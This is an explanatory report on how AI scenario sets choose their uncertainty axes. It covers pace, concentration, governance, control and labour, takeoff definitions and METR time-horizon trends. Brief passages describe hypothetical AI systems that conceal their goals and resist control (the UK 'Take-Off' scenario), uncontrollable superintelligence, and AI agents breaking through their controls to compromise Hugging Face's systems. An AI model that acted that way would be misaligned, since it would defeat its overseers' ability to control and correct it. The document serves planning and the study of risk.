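# The uncertainty axes used to build scenarios of advanced AI

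## What a scenario axis is and how axes produce scenarios

A scenario axis is a dimension, with defined ends, along which the scenarios in a set differ. People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use axes because they face far more open questions than they can write scenarios about, such as how fast the systems will improve, whether developers can keep them under control, who will own them, and what governments will do. They pick a few of these questions, fix the possible answers to each, and combine the answers into a handful of scenarios. The choice of questions matters because the finished scenarios will differ on little else.

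### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used for planning rather than to predict the most likely outcome. The word comes from theatre and film. Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, adopted it for his hypothetical accounts of war after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", and the oil company Shell later built a planning practice around scenarios.

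Published definitions of a scenario agree rather well, although scholars have complained for decades that there is no consensus. For *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected 405 passages containing "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept the 77 that gave actual definitions, and counted the words. In these definitions, a scenario is a narrative about the future and the outside forces that shape it. It should be possible, plausible and free of contradiction, and it belongs to a set whose members differ in some way that matters. The agreement may partly reflect the sample, which came mostly from one school, the workshop-based tradition that grew up around Shell. About a fifth of the vocabulary they counted concerned sets and differences. A scenario set is several scenarios built together to cover different ways the same uncertainties could turn out. Axes give the set common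 dimensions, without which there is no clear way to say how two of its scenarios differ.

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, often with a probability attached. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science's manual for civil servants, distinguishes forecasts from scenarios by what each holds fixed. Most forecasting models project past trends forward. The modeller can vary an assumption, such as economic growth, to get high, medium and low results, but the model's description of how the system works stays the same and goes out of date over longer periods. Scenario builders allow the system itself to change. For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability that AI systems will take over most AI research by the end of 2030, while a scenario builder would describe one future in which they have and one in which they have not, and ask what a ministry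 would need in each.

Builders of AI scenarios tend to leave out probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts likelihoods outside its scope, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considered assigning them to its own AI scenarios but decided against it. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, objects that scenario builders still neglect forecasting, and that it remains unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories. He has a point, and it applies to building a set of scenarios as much as to using one. A builder who rejects a combination as "implausible" has made a rough judgement of probability, with or without a number.

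### From many drivers to a few axes

Scenario builders start from drivers, the trends and forces likely to shape whatever they are planning for. The Government Office for Science asks workshop participants to chart each driver by its importance and the certainty of its outcome. Important drivers with certain outcomes are "predetermined elements", which planners can act on now and which will look much the same in every scenario. The important drivers that remain uncertain are called critical uncertainties, and these can become axes.

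To turn a critical uncertainty into an axis, the participants describe two opposite ways it could play out and treat these as the endpoints of a continuum. One endpoint need not be good and the other bad. In the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet for people who run such workshops, a group begins with at least ten critical uncertainties, sorts them into two categories (for instance, technological and social), and votes for the most important axis in each. The timetable allows 45 to 60 minutes for all of this, in a session of more than three hours.

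The main reason to cut ten uncertainties down to two is that the number of combinations grows quickly. If every axis has two possible values, each new axis doubles the number of combinations, so $k$ axes make $2^k$ of them. Two axes give 4 combinations, five give 32, nine give 512, and all ten uncertainties from the workshop would give 1,024. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters, each chosen because it could change large decisions. As yes-or-no axes, these would make over 33 million combinations. The Centre then cut them to nine by setting aside those that were mainly a cause or a consequence of the others. When axes have more than two values, the number of combinations is found by multiplying together the number of values on each axis. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of seven parameters with six values each, which make 279,936 combinations.

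### What makes an axis usable

To become an axis, a topic such as "openness" or "the pace of AI" needs a stated question, two defined ends, a date, and something observable that would show which end the world is at.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI systems, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The Centre for Future Generations treated Grok 3's training run, at an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, as the largest completed in 2024. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing most of the research that produces better AI systems. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend.

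The three axes below are adapted from parameters in the Centre's list, with a common date of 31 December 2030 added. The two ends of each axis are "yes" and "no".

| Axis | Question | What would count as "yes" by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI R&D | Can AI systems greatly speed up AI research? | AI agents are able to make the whole research process at least three times faster |
| Open weights | Can anyone obtain a very powerful model? | The weights of at least one model trained with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP are public |
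| State rivalry | Are the US and Chinese governments racing for a decisive advantage through AI? | Both have launched very large projects for that purpose, such as investments above 10 billion dollars |

An axis needs a date because, without one, someone who thinks automated AI R&D is certain to arrive eventually and someone who expects it in 2045 would both answer "yes", even though they disagree about whether it will arrive before a plan ends in 2030. AI scenarios also use unusually near dates. The Government Office for Science recommends looking at least five years ahead and usually ten to twenty, but its June 2026 set of AI scenarios defines its axes for 2030 and follows each scenario towards 2040 only in a short outlook.

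Observables are harder to get right. The threefold speed-up is precise, but nobody outside a company can easily measure it, and the Centre for Future Generations counts the capability even if the developer has chosen not to deploy it. To chart progress towards it, the Centre used a proxy, scores on a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The problem with the open-weight test is that its threshold could become outdated. The threshold of $10^{27}$ FLOP was about twice the largest run of 2024, but the Centre also cites a projection that runs of $10^{29}$ FLOP will be feasible by 2030. If the leading system were trained at that scale, a model that just passes the test would have used a hundredth of its compute, so the axis would reveal little about whether the public has anything close to the frontier.

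Yes-or-no axes also ignore intermediate values, so a speed-up of 2.9 counts as "no". The Government Office for Science captures these values by scoring each axis from 1 to 5, and it describes each end of the scale in a paragraph. The ends are plausible extremes for 2030, not absolute limits, so even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026. However, two readers can disagree on whether a given world is a 2 or a 3.

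Descriptive ends also make it easy to commit another fault, packing several things into one end. In the pandemic axis that the Government Office for Science uses to illustrate its worksheet, one end combines a short pandemic with decisive responses, fast vaccine development and no recurrence, and the other end reverses all four. The axis therefore cannot represent a short pandemic in which the vaccine came late.

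### Two axes: the two-by-two matrix

A two-by-two matrix is four scenarios made by crossing two axes with two values each. Crossing the first two axes of the example gives this:

| | **No public model above $10^{27}$ FLOP** | **At least one public model above $10^{27}$ FLOP** |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cannot triple the speed of AI research** | Human researchers set the pace, and a few developers decide who may use the strongest systems | Human researchers set the pace, but anyone can run a powerful model, including people who mean harm |
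| **AI can triple the speed of AI research** | A few developers hold the strongest systems and the means to improve them quickly | Research can move much faster while powerful models circulate freely, so that one developer finds a decisive lead harder to secure |

For each cell, the builders still have to describe life, work and politics in that world, name it, and explain how it developed from the present. They also want the two axes to be independent, since otherwise one or two of the four cells will describe worlds that are implausible.

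Four stories are few enough for a group to remember and argue about, which explains much of the method's popularity. The drawback is that uncertainties left out of the axes still affect the stories. State rivalry is no longer in the table, but whoever writes the lower left cell must still decide whether Washington and Beijing are racing each other. If the writer assumes a race there and a calm world in the cell above, readers will attribute the difference to automated research, when it came from an assumption that nobody discussed.

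### Several axes: morphological analysis

Morphological analysis makes such assumptions explicit by listing every combination of values on several axes and removing the inconsistent ones. Ritchey treats the two-way table as a small case of this method, which may use six or seven dimensions instead of two. With state rivalry restored, the example has three axes and $2^3 = 8$ combinations.

| | Automated AI R&D | Open weights | State rivalry | Verdict |
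|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | keep |
| 2 | no | yes | no | keep |
| 3 | yes | no | no | keep |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | keep |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | keep |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | keep |
| 7 | no | no | yes | strike out |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | strike out |

The Centre for Future Generations' rule that an arms race requires automated AI R&D eliminates combinations 7 and 8. The Centre reasons that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority on that scale unless automated research were producing runaway gains.

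The rule concerns a pair of values, and the whole method works by checking pairs. A group cannot read all 279,936 combinations in Ritchey's field, but it can check whether each pair of values on different axes could hold in the same world, which takes 756 judgements. Nine yes-or-no axes take 144 judgements, against 512 full combinations. Each rejected pair removes every combination that contains it. With yes-or-no axes that is a quarter of the total, or two of the eight here and 128 of 512. A combination can contain several rejected pairs, so these reductions cannot simply be added, but Ritchey reports that the check typically removes 90 per cent or more of a field. As Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, the check tests whether the concepts are clear as well as whether they are compatible, and a group that cannot decide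 whether two values fit together has often failed to say what one of them means.

Checking pairs does not catch every conflict. Any two of three people may fit into a two-seat car, but all three will not. The Centre therefore also looked at some triplets.

Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for rejecting a pair: logical contradiction, empirical implausibility and normative constraint. He wants builders to use normative constraints with care and label them as such. The arms-race rule is empirical, so a reader can dispute it. Governments might well spend heavily on AI because they expect automated research, years before anyone achieves it, and the example's test for state rivalry requires only that the projects exist. A builder who finds that likely should keep all eight combinations.

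Adding alignment as a fourth axis shows that combinations can also be excluded as less relevant. Suppose the axis is whether anyone knows a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work. This gives 16 combinations, of which the arms-race rule leaves 12. The Centre for Future Generations also set aside the pairing of no such method with no automated AI R&D, because misalignment is a less pressing danger while systems are less capable. The pairing is still consistent, and it describes the world of 2025, when the Centre was writing. Removing every combination that contains it leaves ten, but in both of the remaining futures without automated research somebody has solved alignment, which surely nobody intended. Where automated research is absent, it would be better to leave the alignment axis blank and merge the combinations that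 differ only on that axis.

The remaining combinations nearly always have to be merged or selected from, because there are still too many to write up. For its first set of AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science crossed five axes, cut the 32 combinations to 13, and had experts vote for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Centre grouped what remained of its 512 combinations into about ten, merging two when the difference between them would not change a decision. The writing starts after this step, and the table gives limited help with it. The consistency check records that two conditions can coexist but, as Ritchey stresses, not which causes which. In combination 5, AI can speed up research, no very powerful model is public, and two governments are racing. The writer has to decide whether the race led to the secrecy or the other way around.

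## Which axes recur in published AI scenario sets

The pace of AI progress is the most common axis, used in nine of the twelve scenario sets in the table below. Seven sets vary how concentrated AI development is, and six vary governance or relations between states. Four vary whether people can control AI systems, three vary how widely people adopt them, and two vary what happens to work.

### Sets that state their axes

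Eight of the twelve scenario sets list their axes. The broadest two come from the UK Government Office for Science. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), prepared in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit, has five axes: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. The June 2026 set has six: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

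The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its 2025 scenarios from nine parameters, but *The future of AI* presents the scenarios along two axes. The first is whether AI systems that automate research drive rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, leaving narrower applications. The second is whether a single dominant actor or several competing actors develop advanced AI. The table includes only these two axes. Including all nine parameters would add control and state rivalry.

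In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the government's Privy Council Office held a workshop in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, use three variables from it:

- Capability gains follow one of five trajectories up to 2030. The slowest is a stall. The fastest ends in artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive work.
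- Controllability is either high or low.
- The number of actors at the frontier is many, a few (for example, one project each in the United States and China) or one.

Together these give 30 combinations.

The remaining four sets are simpler. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, crosses the concentration of frontier AI with the coherence of its governance in 2035. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses AI advancement (exponential or incremental) with workforce readiness (widespread or limited AI skills). *Four futures for AI* (2026), from the South African trade publication instrumentation.co.za, varies who gets powerful AI and whether oversight keeps pace with it. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) varies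 only the pace of progress, in four trajectories from stalled to accelerating.

### Sets without stated axes

The other four sets describe their scenarios without using a grid of axes. Their entries in the table are inferred here from how the scenarios in each set differ.

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort possible futures by a series of branches. In "AI-Fizzle", progress soon stalls. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, with good results in the first and bad results in the second. In "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse", AI goes far beyond that, and humanity either flourishes or perishes. The set varies capability, and the last two worlds differ on control. The difference between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is harder to assign to an axis, because it depends on how people use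 the technology and who benefits.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how governments respond, from an internationally agreed halt to light regulation. One scenario is a single US national project, so another reader could reasonably add concentration to the row.

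The consulting firm EY comes closer to naming axes in *Four Futures of AI*, which describes paths that technology, regulation and market power could take by 2030. According to The Information, the four futures are growth, through AI agents in business; transformation, in which human-level AI runs enterprises without people; constraint, in which regulation determines the pace; and collapse, in which one entity holds the power. Each future has its own driving factor, and EY does not appear to have combined these factors. For example, none of the four summaries describes strict regulation of a single dominant company.

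*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, models modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. According to BusinessToday's *What AI economy looks like?*, the extreme scenario would probably need both self-improving AI and very rapid adoption. Pace and adoption therefore rise together, and no scenario has capable AI that hardly anyone uses.

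| Set | Axes | Pace or capability | Concentration and access | Governance or state relations | Control | Adoption | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, made in 2023 | stated | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | stated | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CFG, 2025 | stated | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota (CIGI), 2026 | stated | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – |
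| Brandt and Segal (CFR), 2026 | stated | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | stated | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| instrumentation.co.za, 2026 | stated | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| OECD, 2026 | stated | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Aaronson and Barak, 2023 | inferred | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Barnett and Scher (MIRI), 2025 | inferred | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| EY | inferred | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
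| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | inferred | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| **Total** | | **9** | **7** | **6** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

Pace appears more often than concentration only when the count includes sets whose axes were inferred. Among the eight sets with stated axes, each appears in six. The count also includes two sets from the UK office. Without the older one, pace would appear in eight of eleven sets and concentration in six.

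The sets are also not independent of one another, and an axis can recur partly because scenario builders have read earlier sets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, list earlier AI scenario studies, including those of CFG and the OECD and one by Chessen and Chowdhury (2025) for the research organisation RAND.

### Pace and the sponsor's question

Pace is still a good axis to start with because it changes what is at stake in the others, as the Canadian set shows most clearly. Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five scenarios out of their 30 combinations: a stall, fast progress that stays below human level, two or more controllable ASIs, one controllable ASI, and uncontrollable ASI. In the two slower futures, they assumed that people can mostly control AI, since control seems more feasible when systems are less capable. They also reasoned that controllable systems would spread further and so create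 more opportunities for misuse.

They left out the trajectory that ends at roughly human-level AI because they expect many copies of such systems to produce ASI almost immediately. They kept controllable ASI, though they consider it highly unlikely on short timelines, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Control therefore varies only at the top of the capability axis, and the number of actors separates scenarios only where ASI is controllable. This makes the 30-cell grid a branching list much like Aaronson and Barak's.

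One useful scenario that was dropped is poorly controlled AI of moderate ability. Planning for it does not require assuming superintelligence. For example, *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), an article for business leaders, begins with AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The choice of other axes mostly depends on what the sponsor wants to know. The World Economic Forum developed its scenarios with chief strategy officers, who have to hire and train people, and its second axis is workforce skills. The Canadian workshop was about national security, so it asked who would hold the most powerful systems and whether they could control them. MIRI starts from the danger of extinction and varies what governments do about it. The Government Office for Science wants every department to be able to use its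 scenarios, which helps explain why it has the most axes. Concentration fits this pattern less well, because sponsors interested in security, diplomacy and markets all care about it.

The sponsor's question also explains why some sets have no pace axis. Brandt and Segal ask how AI will distribute power among countries, and they use "frontier" to mean whatever AI is most advanced at the time. Their respondents could therefore agree that two or three actors will build frontier AI while imagining systems with very different capabilities. A monopoly on somewhat better office software and a monopoly on ASI would land at the same point on the axis, even though foreign ministries would respond to them very differently.

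A blank in the table may mark a subject that the builders thought important but left out. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say the future will depend on variables that include adoption, public attitudes, the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, and other technologies such as robotics. They mostly left these out or assumed them implicitly, and they invite readers to vary them.

### The UK revision from five uncertainties to six

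The Government Office for Science reviewed its five uncertainties for the 2026 set, decided that they still captured the main questions, and rewrote all the evidence behind them. Its largest change, made after peer review, was to separate labour displacement from adoption so that the two could vary independently. The 2023 axis for use had covered both how much people use AI and what that does to their jobs.

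In 2023, the Government Office for Science scored both "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI 'Wild West'" 3 out of 5 for use. The first scenario centres on automation and a public backlash, while the second is mainly about the spread of systems and tools for malicious purposes. The scores alone don't show how differently the two scenarios affect jobs.

With six axes, the Government Office for Science can directly contrast scenarios that share a capability trajectory. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" in its 2026 set share one, and AI is widely used in both. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers. Augmented Growth is also the only scenario with entirely new themes, which the office added to balance risks with opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately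 avoided any largely benign scenario because it believed policy would have to produce one.

The office also moved "constraints" from the axis for ownership and access to the capability axis, where it considers the connection more direct. In 2023 the term referred to limits on the availability of AI systems, but in 2026 it refers to shortages of compute, data or better algorithms that could slow progress. Limits on availability remain part of the distribution axis, where high costs and restricted releases help to define the low end.

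Finally, the office renamed three axes and settled on "global cooperation" for geopolitics. It says "security" is a clearer title than "safety", but the content changed here too.

### The same label for different things

The safety questions of 2023 were whether developers could interpret AI systems, whether the systems would work reliably in new settings, and whether their behaviour would match society's values. Misuse came under a separate axis, for how AI is used. In the 2026 set, the security axis covers both whether AI acts as intended and how far malicious actors exploit it, so a low score can reflect either problem. "Open Frontier" scores low because attackers generally outpace defenders, and "Take-Off" because AI systems conceal their goals and resist control. Better cyber defence would address much of the problem in Open Frontier but little of it in Take-Off.

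Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat these separately. Their controllability axis measures only whether users can get AI systems to do what they intend, and they point out that malicious users also benefit from such control. A world in which AI obeys everyone, including criminals, would score high on their axis, but the resulting crime would lower its score on the UK security axis.

The meaning of "governance" varies at least as much. Brandt and Segal measure agreement between countries, from all major countries following common, enforced rules to each running its own competing framework. The matrix in instrumentation.co.za looks nearly identical because it also crosses governance with concentration, but its governance axis measures whether audits, accountability and transparency keep up with the technology. If the United States, the European Union and China each enforced strict but incompatible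 rules, Brandt and Segal's axis would place that world near the fragmented end, while the trade publication's would place it near the well-governed end.

The UK axis for global cooperation differs from the others by combining shared governance standards with the degree of military rivalry and the stability of AI supply chains. It leaves out anything the UK government might do, because the office wants departments to test their own policies against the scenarios.

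Of the two entries under "work", workforce readiness, in the World Economic Forum set, is a condition that helps determine how many people lose their jobs, while labour displacement, in the UK set, is the job loss itself. Korinek and colleagues have no axis for job loss because their model calculates unemployment from assumptions about AI. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. Scenario builders who use displacement as an axis can choose to explore a world with capable AI and little job loss, whereas a modeller has to find assumptions that produce it.

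Even the pace axis covers different ranges in the Canadian and UK sets, so a "slow" or "fast" scenario in one is not equivalent to a scenario with the same label in the other. The slowest Canadian trajectory leaves AI in 2030 barely better than today's, while the lowest UK score already represents substantial improvement. At the fast end, the UK scale stops at systems that outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, while the Canadian scale extends to an intelligence that might exceed all of humanity combined.

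The World Economic Forum uses an axis that runs from incremental to exponential progress. It measures capability by the average score of the five best models on MMMU, a test that combines text and images. That average was already 84.2 out of 100, so it would soon be too close to the maximum to distinguish the two ends of the axis.

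## Timelines and takeoff speed

The pace axis usually combines timelines and takeoff speed. A timeline is the date when forecasters expect AI to reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast capability grows from roughly human level to far beyond it.

Timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently. AI might match human experts in 2028 and take another fifteen years to move far beyond them, which would give governments little time to prepare but let them correct mistakes as they go along. Or it might match experts only in 2045 and far surpass them within a year, which would give governments almost two decades to prepare but then hardly any time to change course.

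### Definitions of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measures takeoff by the calendar time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom also expresses the speed as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

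Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI supplies most of the effort, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises about as quickly. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is useful for thinking about causes, but neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate a speed from it.

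Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff therefore involves rapid growth, since doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year output doubles about every 23 years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff and argued that it would bring large effects sooner than a fast one, because weaker systems would change the economy before the strongest ones arrived. The test is a poor early indicator because a fast takeoff might be well under way before it was clear from output figures.

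In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within about a year if they made it a priority. His median estimate was about three years. Davidson counts what AI could do, so slow adoption by employers does not make takeoff slower by his measure.

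Since 2025, much of the debate has been about a takeoff that needs no additional chips. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve the algorithms and data behind their successors, which then do the same research faster. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), focus on a number $r$: how many times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest version, AI does all the research and the effort grows in proportion to performance. Each doubling of performance then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last, but the effort comes in twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

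$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

If $r$ is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is 1, the pace stays constant. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long, and the explosion fizzles out. The main objection is that research also needs computing power for experiments, which software alone cannot supply. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

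In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think advanced AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. The combined total will therefore grow faster once AI labour rivals human labour in size. They expect uneven gains, with mathematics moving faster than drug development, which has to wait for trials. People would not speed up either, so they would have less time to make decisions in a crisis like the 13-day Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace.

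These definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose AI takes two years to go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, but law and habit keep most of it out of workplaces for another decade. Davidson's measure would show a takeoff slightly faster than his median, while Christiano's would not show one yet. A scenario set that includes a "fast takeoff" therefore needs to specify what is growing and between which two points.

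### Time horizons and doubling times

The most widely used evidence on the current pace is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by a US non-profit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the probability that the system completes it is

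$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. It does not measure how long the system runs, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR first put the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 137 minutes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD's scenario paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), gives its 80 per cent horizon as only 26 minutes. The gap between the two is 2.4 doublings, or almost ten months of progress at four months per doubling. If a scenario builder writes "AI can do day-long tasks" without giving a success rate, readers could disagree by that much about when AI reaches the milestone.

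Growth in the horizon is roughly exponential, so the doubling time makes a large difference to forecasts. METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
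|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), for the trend since 2024 | 10 months |
| 4 months | Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate in April 2026 | 13.5 months |
| 7 months | The longer-run trend that the OECD and UK scenario builders cite | 24 months |

Counting from spring 2026, AI would reach month-long software tasks in early 2027, mid-2027 or spring 2028. All three dates are well before 2030, when most of the scenario sets end.

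The seven-month doubling time looks too long for recent models. The Government Office for Science cites it in its 2026 scenarios, but also reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, so the horizon doubled about every three months. With a seven-month doubling time, it would have reached only about 39 minutes.

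The fast trend may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes some of the speed to a rapid increase in the share of computing power developers spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Once that share is large, it can no longer grow so quickly, so the post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which is where the worked example starts. METR's estimates also change when it revises its methods. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added more long tasks, raised GPT-5's estimate from 137 to 214 minutes, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. METR fits an exponential trend because it has seen no sign of slowing, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the data cannot show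 whether a plateau is coming. Fitting an S-curve to that part alone could produce very different ceilings from small differences in the data.

### How scenario sets encode pace

Hobbs and colleagues use evidence up to October 2025 to describe four trajectories to 2030, but don't assign them probabilities. Each trajectory has a rule for how task length grows. The table applies these rules to software, assuming the first doubling takes seven months.

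| Trajectory | Rule for task length | Time for four doublings | Time for ten doublings | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice the observed level | Never | Never | Does tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last | 43 months | 25 years | Does well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days |
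| Progress continues | The doubling time stays the same | 28 months | 70 months | Does many professional digital tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last | 24 months | 46 months | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

The "continues" and "accelerates" trajectories are hard to tell apart at first. After four doublings they are only four months apart, which is small compared with METR's own revisions, but after ten they are two years apart. By the time the data can distinguish them, much of the acceleration may have already happened.

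The accelerating rule also becomes unrealistic if extended far enough, because each doubling is shorter than the last and an unlimited number of them would fit into 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary. They find that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30 per cent and in 2034 with 3 per cent. Even with a constant doubling time, it would arrive by 2037. They stop every projection at a task length of one month, where they assume the measure no longer means much. Their month is a calendar month of 43,830 minutes, including nights and weekends, whereas METR counts working time. A working month is less than a quarter as long, a difference of about two doublings, or 15 months at their rate.

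Besides these rules, Hobbs and colleagues based the OECD scenarios on expert interviews and on nine indicators of AI ability, from language to physical manipulation, each scored from 1 to 5. A single pace for all nine would hide large differences. The length of tasks that AI can manage was doubling every 2.5 months in scientific questions but every 20 months in autonomous driving. The paper therefore includes variants such as "Digital-Only AI", in which software keeps progressing while robots lag behind.

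The UK set has three capability trajectories. In the slowest, AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person days, at least in fields such as software where a computer can check the answer. In the middle trajectory, it completes tasks that would take a person a month or longer, and in the fastest, it pursues goals over any length of time. The Government Office for Science did not simply extrapolate from METR's data, which it says do not directly measure messier work.

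The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked its panel how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress is by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In results published in late 2025, before the models of 2026 were released, the average expert gave the slow scenario 28 per cent and the rapid one 23 per cent, which leaves about half for moderate progress.

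Despite their names, most of these trajectories describe how capable AI is by 2030, so they cover timelines more than takeoff speed. The UK set does include two futures in which very capable AI arrives from 2029. In "Transformation Economy", AI does much of the research on new AI, but shortages of compute and data bring diminishing returns. In "Take-Off", AI sets off rapid self-improvement. None of the five main narratives describes progress that slows for years and then takes off. That possibility appears only in the notes on the period to 2040, where the Government Office for Science warns that a breakthrough after a slowdown could find institutions unprepared. A ministry that plans only with the main narratives could easily miss it.

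### How endpoints drift

Labels such as "stall" and "continue" describe the future relative to the time of writing, so in AI they go out of date quickly. In the OECD's stalled scenario, the best systems of 2030 complete four-hour software tasks half the time. Hobbs and colleagues published the paper in February 2026, and the UK set reports a horizon of 12 hours for that same month. METR's move to a different version of its task suite accounts for part of the increase, but not nearly all of it. The stalled scenario's estimate for software tasks in 2030 was therefore already too low when it was published. Progress could still stall at today's level, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, but AI systems would then be more capable than the scenario describes.

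Even the lowest score on the UK scale describes AI more capable than that of 2026. Systems at this level write nearly all code, have a basic ability to learn after deployment, and work about as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks. The scale therefore leaves out a future in which AI improves little after mid-2026.

The middle of the scale is also uncertain. If "continued" progress means that the horizon doubles every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it passes a working month in 2028 and reaches almost two years of work by the end of 2030. If it doubles every 89 days, the same calculation gives more than 5,000 years of work, a number with no useful meaning. "A month or longer" covers both results, so a planner cannot tell from the label alone how large a change to prepare for.

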